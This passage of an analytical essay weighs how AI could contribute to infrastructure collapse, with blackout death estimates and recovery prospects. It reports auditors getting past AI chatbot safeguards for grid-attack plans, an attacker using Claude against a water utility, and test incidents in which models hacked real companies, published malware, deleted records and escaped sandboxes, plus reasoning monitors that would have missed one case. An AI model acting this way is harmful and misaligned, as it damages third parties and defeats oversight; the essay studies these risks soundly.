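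US government auditors reached a similar result with ordinary consumer products. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of four popular AI platforms, two of which produced plans for physical attacks on the electricity grid in less than 12 hours each. The platforms' safeguards reacted in every case, but the auditors got past them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the information was usable. Each grid plan concerned sites in one city, so it was much smaller in scale than GovAI's scenario, which involves dozens to hundreds of targets.

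### The record of real attacks

The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 prepared carefully and struck at several points within 30 minutes. Operators restored power after several hours by switching to manual control, but they had to work under constraints long afterward. A second attack, in December 2016, used malware to cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. AI had no known role in either attack.

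Researchers at UC Santa Cruz (2024) later obtained malware that hackers had used against Ukraine's grid and ran it in a simulated control system to see how it affected the equipment. Alvaro Cardenas, who led the work, said that such attacks had caused local blackouts but no system-wide collapse, which would leave the whole country without power for several days. Russia has also bombarded Ukraine's power stations and substations since October 2022, but the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) found that the authorities had prevented wholesale collapse and kept critical services running, though with cutbacks.

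More attacks followed in 2025. SecurityBrief US reports that Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, found that a hacking group attacked eight Ukrainian internet providers and later targeted heat and power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland. The Polish operators kept control throughout and there was no blackout. CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, attributes this to good coordination between energy companies and government response teams. These accounts do not establish that AI played a part.

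The clearest case of AI involvement is an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, described in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The attacker was looking for data to steal and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write a 17,000-line program for this and revise it during the intrusion. Claude also identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target, which was more dangerous than the data theft the attacker had planned. The attacker told Claude to break in, but the attempt failed because the utility had decent passwords. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything beyond the gateway.

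A larger wave of attacks reached US water systems in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counts more than 100 affected facilities, 30 of them in Minnesota. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. On August 19 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device found in many kinds of infrastructure. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reported that this device had played a key role in the water attacks. Officials have confirmed that AI wrote some of the attack code, but this doesn't show that AI was needed at any of the facilities.

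Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The wider power supply was unaffected. The only link between this case and AI is one security expert's judgment, made with medium confidence, that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Nobody has shown that the hackers used AI in the British attack. In November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online pension and benefit systems down. *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* (Blakeley, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying that the attack had been "enabled by AI." This is an official attribution, but the phrase could cover anything from translating an email to automating the break-in.

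The experts Sabin interviewed thought that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers get into these systems. It saves them time and lets them exploit existing weaknesses without first studying specialized equipment, which they sometimes had to buy. This fits the record, since attacks have become more numerous but not much more destructive. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the US grid had still not suffered a large-scale breach in March 2026, although a senior energy official warned that the grid's growth was giving adversaries more places to attack. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, expect worse, and warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely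 targets. Many of these companies sell AI or security services, but they also see more attacks than most outsiders do.

### AI systems that act outside their instructions

An AI system can also break into computers that nobody meant it to attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such cases on July 30. Anthropic found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others of similar severity.

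In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents, all of which happened in tests where Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. They were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

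In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 got online and uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and it deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realized they were real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode.

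Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as close to operational failures, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. The September assessment is more critical and describes two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm. To test the first explanation, researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran it from points in the incident. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

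In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30 percent of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may be a poor guide to behavior in real situations. Anthropic also found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the assigned task, or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access for a separate investigation.

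Other tests have gone wrong too. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration error can't explain every case.

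None of these accounts describes an attack on a power or water system, but the incidents show that a model can do real damage while pursuing only the narrow task it was given. They also show how the damage could spread. Many organizations run Python software, so a malicious package in a shared repository could make otherwise unconnected systems fail together. There were only fifteen installations, but the attack did not have to be repeated for each one.

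*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers much worse incidents, including one in which an AI system revokes administrators' access and keeps optimizing while the services it manages fail. The paper compares the possible damage to that of Hurricane Maria, which left Puerto Rico without electricity for months and severely disrupted health care and supply chains. Maria did about $90 billion of damage, equal to 87 percent of the island's annual output. The same share of US annual output would exceed $20 trillion. The comparison only indicates how bad such an event might be, and the 2026 incidents, which ended within days at most, are weak evidence that one is likely.

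### Errors by AI in charge of infrastructure

Grid operators already use AI to forecast electricity demand. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes forecasts that look minutes to days ahead and draw on weather, holidays and people's habits. Better forecasts let operators schedule enough reserves to avoid rolling blackouts. But if a model underestimated demand before a heat wave, operators might schedule too little generation and have to cut off some customers. If many utilities used the same model, they could all make that mistake on the same day and have no power to spare for one another.

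People can catch such errors if they are still watching and know what to do. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) worry that this will become less common. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks, and they expect it to gradually displace human workers. That would leave fewer chances for people to step in during an emergency or to change course later. AI in turn depends on data centers, electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the AI that a utility relied on to restore power, unless the data centers and the links to them had their own backup supplies.

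Pendleton and colleagues compare the adoption of AI in infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water. The report calls for stronger safeguards now, before AI becomes so embedded that problems are difficult and prohibitively expensive to fix. Competition, however, may push operators to adopt AI before they have made it safe.

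The case that AI could damage infrastructure rests on how exposed infrastructure is becoming, not on a history of blackouts caused by AI. The evidence on how well companies manage AI is also indirect. RAND, a research organization, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that were already expanding their use of AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. Utilities may be more careful than most firms, because they have long experience with equipment that can kill people. The potential damage also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. A model that recommends a schedule to an engineer can cause less trouble than one that opens and closes switches itself.

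### Cryptography and communications

A few standard cryptographic methods protect a large part of the internet by keeping messages private and letting computers check who sent them, so many systems share any weakness in these methods. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of them while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

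A serious enough weakness in a widely used cryptographic method could cause a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail for the same reason. For example, devices often use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Someone who could forge the signature might get malicious software accepted by every device that relied on the same method, at thousands of organizations that had nothing else in common. Attackers would avoid much of the target-by-target work in GovAI's scenario, but they would still need a way to deliver the software and would have to know what it should do to each kind of equipment.

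The statement does not show that anyone can do this. The companies say the weaknesses "aren’t an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They have not published their methods, and the statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how much infrastructure depends on them or how practical an attack would be. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that a collapse of cryptography is not imminent. That seems a fair reading, though the companies now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. Utilities may take longer, because they often have trouble updating equipment that has to keep running.

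Broken cryptography would not in itself stop calls from connecting or data from flowing, but people could trust them less. A large attack could still make it harder to organize a response. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an AI-enabled attack on several sectors would degrade digital communications, and CISA, which is supposed to coordinate the US response, has no clear power to direct other agencies.

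### What AI does for defenders

The same abilities help defenders, since an operator can use AI to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does. Anthropic and OpenAI say they look for cryptographic weaknesses to give defenders time to act, and they reported their findings to the US government before announcing them. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to fix vulnerabilities together, as S&P Global reports. The order also told federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

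AI could shorten blackouts too. The US Department of Energy, in a report covered by Utility Dive, said that AI could predict the impact of outages and send repair crews where they would help most. It could also spot unusual behavior in equipment before anything breaks. These uses would help against attacks, and also against accidents and storms, which operators face far more often than skilled attackers.

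It is hard to tell whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Attackers can try a new tool immediately, while a utility may have to interrupt an essential service to test or install a fix. Small utilities are also short of staff and money. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. But the defenses that worked in Monterrey and Poland were fairly ordinary. Much of the current danger seems to come from known, unfixed weaknesses, and operators can reduce it by fixing them even if AI is no better at defense than at attack.

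Using AI for defense can also create a new dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a country cut off from advanced AI would lose defensive capability just as the threat was growing. AI monitors can also be fooled. When Anthropic tested its new safeguards on the 2026 incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that checked the models' written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

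### The distance to the four cases

The evidence only just supports treating Case 1 as possible. No recorded cyberattack has caused a blackout close to that size, but GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to cause one.

Case 2 is about as far beyond Case 1 as Case 1 is beyond the record. If Case 2 lasted two years, it would affect about 80 times as many people as Case 1 for about 100 times as long, making it roughly 8,000 times as large. An attacker who had to break into each target separately would probably need far more capacity than any state has. A common-mode failure could narrow the gap, and the shared software repository and the cryptographic weaknesses make that possibility worth taking seriously. But grids on different continents use different equipment, and the failure would have to last for years while engineers tried to fix it.

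Case 3 would require an AI system to keep opposing the repair crews. The models in the 2026 incidents did nothing like this. They pursued their assigned tasks, and Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence left no doubt that its targets were real. These incidents are weak evidence about whether future systems might seek lasting control.

The evidence for Case 4 is different because no attack or blackout has to happen first. If Pendleton and colleagues are right, utilities could gradually lose the ability to manage without AI as experienced staff leave without being replaced. But relying on AI is far from being permanently unable to direct or replace it. The Ukrainian operators in 2015 could switch to manual control because they still had hand-operated equipment and people who knew how to use it.

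## How far the damage spreads and how many people die

Water pumps stop when the power fails, whether the cause is an AI-enabled attack, a software error or a storm. Ordinary disasters are therefore good evidence of how far damage from an AI-caused failure would spread, except that an attacker might strike again during repairs.

### How a blackout grows

In the Iberian blackout, a local problem cut the whole peninsula off from neighboring grids in 24 seconds. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, generators in Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57. Generators supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more megawatts were lost one second later. Generators disconnect to prevent damage when the voltage gets too high. But some of these had been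 holding the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and drove more generators past their limits. By 12:33:21, the power lines to France and Morocco had tripped.

Both countries had an automatic defense that cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. This works when there is too little generation to meet demand. It failed here because the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise their voltage.

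The blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada in August 2003 spread more slowly. A hot power line sagged into a tree and shut down, and its power moved to other lines, which overloaded one after another over about an hour. William Graham described this to Congress in 2008, in a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics. In 2003 the protective equipment disconnected everything in time, so nothing burned out and operators restored power within two days.

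If the protective equipment fails too, the blackout can destroy large transformers, which are hard to replace because most are custom-built and they cost too much for utilities to keep many spares. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review of the published evidence, says delivery takes 12 to 24 months for a transformer built in the United States and nearly three years for one from overseas. The length of a blackout may therefore depend more on how much equipment breaks than on how many people lose power.

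A common-mode failure can disable many systems at once, without spreading from one to the next. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Backup computers did not help if they ran the same software, and technicians had to restart many machines by hand. The crashes at airlines, banks and hospitals then disrupted services for customers and patients, so the common-mode failure also started many small cascades. Still, the update reached less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers.

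### From the first hours to the next harvest

The first hours of a blackout resemble the start of the one in Spain and Portugal, when traffic lights, card payments and then phones failed. Towns that store water in raised tanks can keep the taps running for a while without pumps, but tall buildings may lose pressure almost immediately. People who rely on ventilators or oxygen machines at home can use them only until the batteries run out.

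Over the next few days, refrigerated food spoils, cash runs short, and hospitals use up their generator fuel. US hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside support. Graham agreed at the hearing that the average city has about three days' supply of food. Deliveries depend on fuel, passable roads and a way to place orders, so shops may stay empty even if warehouses are full.

After some weeks, medicines run out. Dialysis needs electricity and a lot of clean water. When sewage pumps stop, sewage can contaminate drinking water just as treatment plants run short of chemicals. Backup generators start to break down from constant use. Repair crews may also have trouble reaching one another, which slows repairs.

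If a blackout lasts for months, it begins to affect the next harvest. Farmers need diesel at sowing and harvest, and modern yields depend on factory-made fertilizer and pesticides. A farm that misses the sowing season cannot make up for it if the power returns a month later.

Puerto Rico went through most of this sequence after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households and found that the average household spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage between the hurricane and the end of the year. The island avoided the final stage because ships and aircraft kept bringing food and fuel from places that still had power.

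### What limits the spread

The Iberian blackout barely spread past the Pyrenees. The lines to France tripped, which cut the peninsula off from outside power but protected the grid on the other side. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, and ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of Europe. Grids on different continents are mostly unconnected, so an electrical cascade cannot cross an ocean. A worldwide blackout would require a common-mode failure or many separate failures.

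Separation also limits how much power a grid can import in an emergency. Texas runs its own grid, with few links to its neighbors. When extreme cold froze power plants and gas equipment in February 2021, the state could import very little power. Operators saved the grid by cutting off millions of customers, a defense that had failed in Spain, and later said the grid had been less than five minutes from total collapse. But the cuts also hit some gas facilities that supplied the power plants, which made the shortage worse.

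Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few plants that can start unaided, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start larger plants nearby. They build up islands of working grid and then join them together. Power from a neighboring grid makes this much faster. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia, the regions nearest to France and Morocco, had power again by about 17:00. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. If every grid were down, operators could still build islands from their own plants, but they would have no outside power to speed up the work.

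Newer equipment may limit the damage. In *Surfing the Wave*, a study of grid security for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2025) writes that the United States now has more than five million solar installations. An attacker would have to disable far more targets than when a few large plants supplied almost all the power, and advanced batteries could help restart the grid and keep power islands around hospitals running. But Stockton also warns that small generators often share the same weaknesses, so one flaw could stop production in several regions at once. Security rules for these devices are mostly voluntary.

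Cuba repeatedly lost its whole grid and restarted it in 2026. KSL's *Cuba plunges into darkness as electric grid collapses*, a Reuters story from August 2026, describes a blackout affecting about 10 million people after three nationwide ones in July. By September the grid had collapsed at least six times that year, according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (2026). The blackouts kept returning because the power plants were still old and fuel was still short under a US oil blockade.

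### Deaths in measured blackouts

Officials usually count only deaths with an obvious link to a blackout, such as a death in a house fire started by a candle. A broader method estimates how many people would have died anyway and subtracts that from the number who did. The difference, called excess deaths, includes the death of a heart patient whose ambulance came late, but it is also affected by chance variation and anything else unusual that happened that week.

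The official death count for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was eight. Four of these deaths involved fires or fumes from substitutes for mains power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, fitted a statistical model to daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, holidays and the pandemic. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days (plausible range 28 to 300), mostly among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. One plausible reason for the full-week result in Spain is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

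The evidence for even this modest toll is not strong. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range that included zero, and noted that similar rises had occurred in earlier years (*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, 2025). The blackout also interrupted electronic death reporting for a few days, so officials would have been slow to notice a much larger toll.

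Puerto Rico's toll was far higher, though estimates varied widely with the method. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Kishore and colleagues surveyed a sample of households about deaths and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498 because the sample contained few deaths. In the survey, about a third of the deaths were attributed to delayed or interrupted health care. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) instead used death records, adjusted for the many people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, a figure the government adopted.

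Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. Journalists at BuzzFeed News compared total deaths with the number expected and estimated that the storm caused about 700. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City.

The table compares these events by person-hours, meaning the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they went without it. The person-hours and rates are rough calculations. The Texas row uses a University of Houston survey in which 69 percent of residents lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

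| Event | People without power | Average duration | Person-hours | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | About a day | 0.2 billion | 90 | 0.5 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 6.7 billion | 2,975 to 4,645 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Texas, 2021 | 18 million | 42 hours | 0.8 billion | 246 to about 700 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Spain, 2025 | 48 million | About 10 hours | 0.5 billion | 167 | 0.3 |

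The rates are surprisingly similar, but some of that must be coincidence. The Puerto Rican deaths include people killed by the hurricane itself, the Texan deaths include people who would have frozen to death anyway, and Spain had mild weather. If the same rates applied to the 16.8 billion person-hours in Case 1, about 5,000 to 15,000 people would die in a week, a toll comparable to that of a severe heat wave.

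No later blackout appears to have affected more people at once than the Iberian one. The blackouts in Aceh, Indonesia, in November and December 2025 were probably larger in person-hours, since they affected 5.6 million people, some of whom waited weeks for power. They came with deadly floods, so it's hard to say how many people the blackouts killed. The number of people affected in Case 1 has a precedent. The Indian blackout of July 31, 2012 covered a region of more than 620 million people, although many of them had no electricity to begin with, and it ended within a day.

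### Software failures and hospitals

Researchers have measured the disruption from the CrowdStrike failure better than any deaths it caused. Tully and colleagues (2025) monitored internet-connected services at 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 of them. About a fifth of the affected services, such as those for records and scans, dealt directly with patient care. Losing these for a few hours can delay treatment, but the researchers did not track what happened to patients.

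There is better evidence on deaths from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, used records from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, to compare attacked hospitals with similar hospitals that were not attacked. The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack. About four in 100 patients already in the hospital when an attack began died there, compared with a normal rate of about three in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

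That total leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulances had to go elsewhere. Other attacks had smaller recorded effects. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found that the 2017 WannaCry attack reduced admissions at affected English hospitals but did not measurably increase deaths. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a test result contributed to a patient's death.

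These tolls are low partly because other hospitals were open, so a patient who couldn't get a scan in one hospital could usually get one a few miles away. If every hospital in a country lost its computers on the same day, deaths might rise by more than the increase from three to four, because there would be nowhere to send the most urgent cases. Nobody has measured that situation, and multiplying the figures for single hospitals would not give a reliable forecast.

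### Models of larger blackouts

*Business Blackout* (2015), published by Lloyd's with the University of Cambridge, contains the best-known model of an extreme blackout, a scenario in which a cyberattack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. Some places regain power within a day, while others wait for weeks. The scenario costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most extreme version. At the $143 per person per day implied by GovAI's estimate for Case 1, these totals equal the cost of all 93 million people losing power for about 18 and 75 days, though they also include lost trade and damaged supply chains.

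Lloyd's expects deaths to rise as health and safety systems fail, but its summary gives no figure. Its later global scenarios also estimate economic losses. In one, a major cyberattack costs the world economy $3.5 trillion. In another, a solar storm costs between $1.2 trillion and $9.1 trillion over five years, and Insurtech Insights' *Lloyd's Highlights Extreme Space Weather Risks* puts the worst case at up to 1.4 percent of world output. Such models assume that markets, governments and insurers keep working, so we can't use them to judge whether a disaster could destroy those institutions.

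Solar storms are relevant because they could damage transformers over a wide area, turning a blackout of days into one of years. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* cites a simulation in which a storm as strong as that of 1921 damages or destroys more than 300 US transformers and leaves 130 million people without power. Full recovery would take four to ten years. NERC, the grid reliability body, argued in 2012 that such storms would cause only temporary instability. Each side has criticized the other's model.

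A geomagnetic storm in 1989 offers some support for both. It cut power to six million people in Quebec for nine hours, and the grid collapsed so quickly that its transformers probably had no time to overheat. The same storm destroyed a large transformer in New Jersey, where the power stayed on.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Politicians and commentators often repeat a figure from a novel when they say that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 percent of Americans. At the 2008 hearing, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the then-unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which an electromagnetic pulse shuts down the country's infrastructure. A year later, 90 percent of the population is dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic.

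Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range," and added that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people. He reasoned that 10 percent of the population would be 30 million, which was probably about how many could survive in a basically rural economy.

Later speakers treated the number as an official finding. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee there were essentially two estimates, that two-thirds of Americans would die or that 90 percent would. Woolsey referred the senators to the commission's 2008 report. But The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes commission member Lowell Wood, who put the commission's estimate at "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Wood personally expected most Americans to die. The 2019 review found no published model behind the 90 percent figure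 and could not verify a primary source for it. It also says the commission's chairman gave no estimate of deaths in testimony, which overlooks Graham's answer to Bartlett.

Graham's argument depends heavily on which historical period one chooses. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, which suggests that a tenth of 300 million people could survive. But it had 76 million in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity, which suggests that a quarter could. In 1930 the country fed 123 million people although only about one farm in ten had electricity, but by then farmers could buy tractors and fuel from industries that had it.

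The comparison could also be too optimistic. Americans in 1900 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, and far more of them lived near their food. A population that lost power in January would have to survive until the harvest before the land's long-term capacity mattered. So the 90 percent figure could be right for a year with no repairs and no outside help, but nobody has shown that it is. The figure is a guess about how many people a rural economy could support, but it is presented as a forecast of deaths within a year.

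### Feeding people without industry

The engineer David Denkenberger has worked on this problem for more than a decade and founded ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after global disasters. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that feeding the world's population without industry is technically feasible. People could eat crops that now go to animals and biofuels, waste less food and farm more land. Denkenberger and colleagues (2017) found that everyone could still eat if smoke or dust also blocked much of the sunlight, provided governments had made some preparations. The additional foods would include mushrooms grown on dead trees and extracts from leaves.

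*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of infrastructure. In the first year, farmers ration their remaining fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, and yields fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once these supplies run out, yields are 35 to 48 percent below normal. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose much less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs.

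A 48 percent fall in crop yields need not starve half of humanity, as a rough calculation shows. Cassidy and colleagues (2013) found that people directly eat only 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat another 36 percent, and the rest goes mainly to biofuels and other industrial uses. The 52 percent left after such a fall would be almost as much as people now eat directly. People would lose most of their meat and milk, though animals could still graze on land unsuitable for crops.

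The calculation assumes that farmers plant as much land as before, which would be hard without working tractors, and that the food reaches the people who need it. The second assumption seems weaker to me. Cities depend on grain from hundreds or thousands of miles away, and moving it without diesel, phones or payments would take organization that a worldwide blackout would undermine. Famines have often killed people in countries that had enough food overall. Denkenberger and colleagues have made a good case that avoiding mass starvation is technically possible, but a frightened government might hoard grain or go to war over it.

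### From Case 1 to Case 2

A two-year Case 2 would be about 8,000 times as large as Case 1. At the death rates in the table, it would kill 40 million to 120 million people, or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 percent of humanity. That is far short of the "large part of the population" in the description of the case. The remaining deaths would have to come from hunger, thirst and disease on a scale that no measured blackout has caused.

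There are good reasons to expect such deaths. In every event in the table, people outside the affected area could send food, fuel and repair crews, and the power came back before people had to depend on local farming. In Case 2, the blackout affects everyone and outlasts all stocks of food and medicine. The death rate per hour would therefore probably rise over time, although nobody knows how steeply. A one-week global blackout would be much closer to Case 1 than its size suggests, because most stocks would last and most equipment would still work. A two-year blackout in one large country could be deadlier, unless other countries supplied it with food.

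None of this evidence suggests that losing infrastructure alone would cause human extinction. Roughly 700 million people live without electricity today. Many would suffer from losing imported food, fuel and medicine, but they already know how to cook, farm and get water without a grid. Radiation from nuclear power stations, which need electricity to cool their fuel, could still reach them. Three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011 after a tsunami knocked out their power, and a long worldwide blackout could cause similar accidents at many sites. But the contamination at Fukushima was regional, and even dozens of such accidents would leave large parts of the world habitable. If the 90 percent figure were correct and applied to every country, more than 800 million people would still be alive, about as many as lived on Earth in the mid-eighteenth century.

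## Whether civilization would recover

Even hundreds of millions of survivors could fail to rebuild. Bostrom thinks they would probably succeed eventually, and he argues that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery. An endless cycle of collapses is even harder to explain, because Bostrom sets demanding conditions for one. Researchers have since looked for obstacles that might be permanent and tried to estimate how long rebuilding would take.

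### Slow recovery and no recovery

If people took 5,000 years to rebuild after Case 2, about 200 generations would live with the consequences, but the collapse would not be permanent. Most definitions of existential catastrophe would exclude it, because humanity would still have nearly all its possible future ahead.

Survivors would find it hard to tell a slow recovery from a permanent failure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some obstacle makes recovery impossible, and that otherwise recovery takes 3,700 years on average and is equally likely to come in any year. After 1,000 years without recovery, the chance that the obstacle exists would have risen only to 13 percent. After 10,000 years it would be 62 percent. The 10 percent is invented, but in general a delay is weak evidence of permanent failure unless it is much longer than people expected. Survivors would learn far more by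 identifying the obstacle.

In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) found that some writers use "recovery" to mean regaining industry, others present-day technology, and others a space program that could settle other worlds. Arepo thinks the last meaning comes closest to what matters, since most of the value of a very long future may lie beyond Earth. Arepo also sees little point in dividing outcomes into recoverable and unrecoverable, because every setback leaves some probability of success.

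This is a fair complaint about the estimates that follow, most of which concern the return of industry. A society with local power grids, vaccines and decent government might meet Sienicki and Sienicki's standard for recovery, which requires only a worthwhile future, and still never leave the planet. But the return of industry is a useful milestone on either view. People would probably need industry to reach the more ambitious goals, and its return would show that they had overcome most of the obstacles that a collapse creates.

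### Whether the survivors would die out first

People can rebuild only if they live through the first few decades. Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, wrote an essay on whether a collapse of civilization would soon drive humanity extinct. Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems failing together for more than six months. Case 2 would probably meet that definition.

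In the Rodriguez scenario closest to Case 2, half the world's population dies, but roads, buildings and power lines survive and the climate stays the same. Rodriguez doubts that civilization would then collapse everywhere, but considers what would happen if it did. The remaining food and supplies would last the 4 billion survivors between several months and a year. Hunger and fighting might then reduce the population to between 10 million and 100 million. Leftover goods could last this smaller population from a year to a decade or more, a period Rodriguez calls the grace period. People could use that time to learn to farm, fish and purify water, and any who had been among the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers would already know how.

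Far more people die in this account than in Denkenberger's calculations of how much food the world could grow without industry, mainly because Rodriguez expects armed groups to hoard supplies, while the crop models cover only what is technically possible. Even so, Rodriguez considers extinction exceedingly unlikely in this scenario, "very unlikely" after a nuclear winter that kills 90 percent of people, and "fairly unlikely" after a war that kills 99.99 percent. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

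One reason extinction would be less likely is that survivors would live in many places. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others'. If there were also a 1 percent chance of something that killed every group, such as a new disease, the risk of extinction would be at least 1 percent, about 30 times higher. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared threats would raise the estimate.

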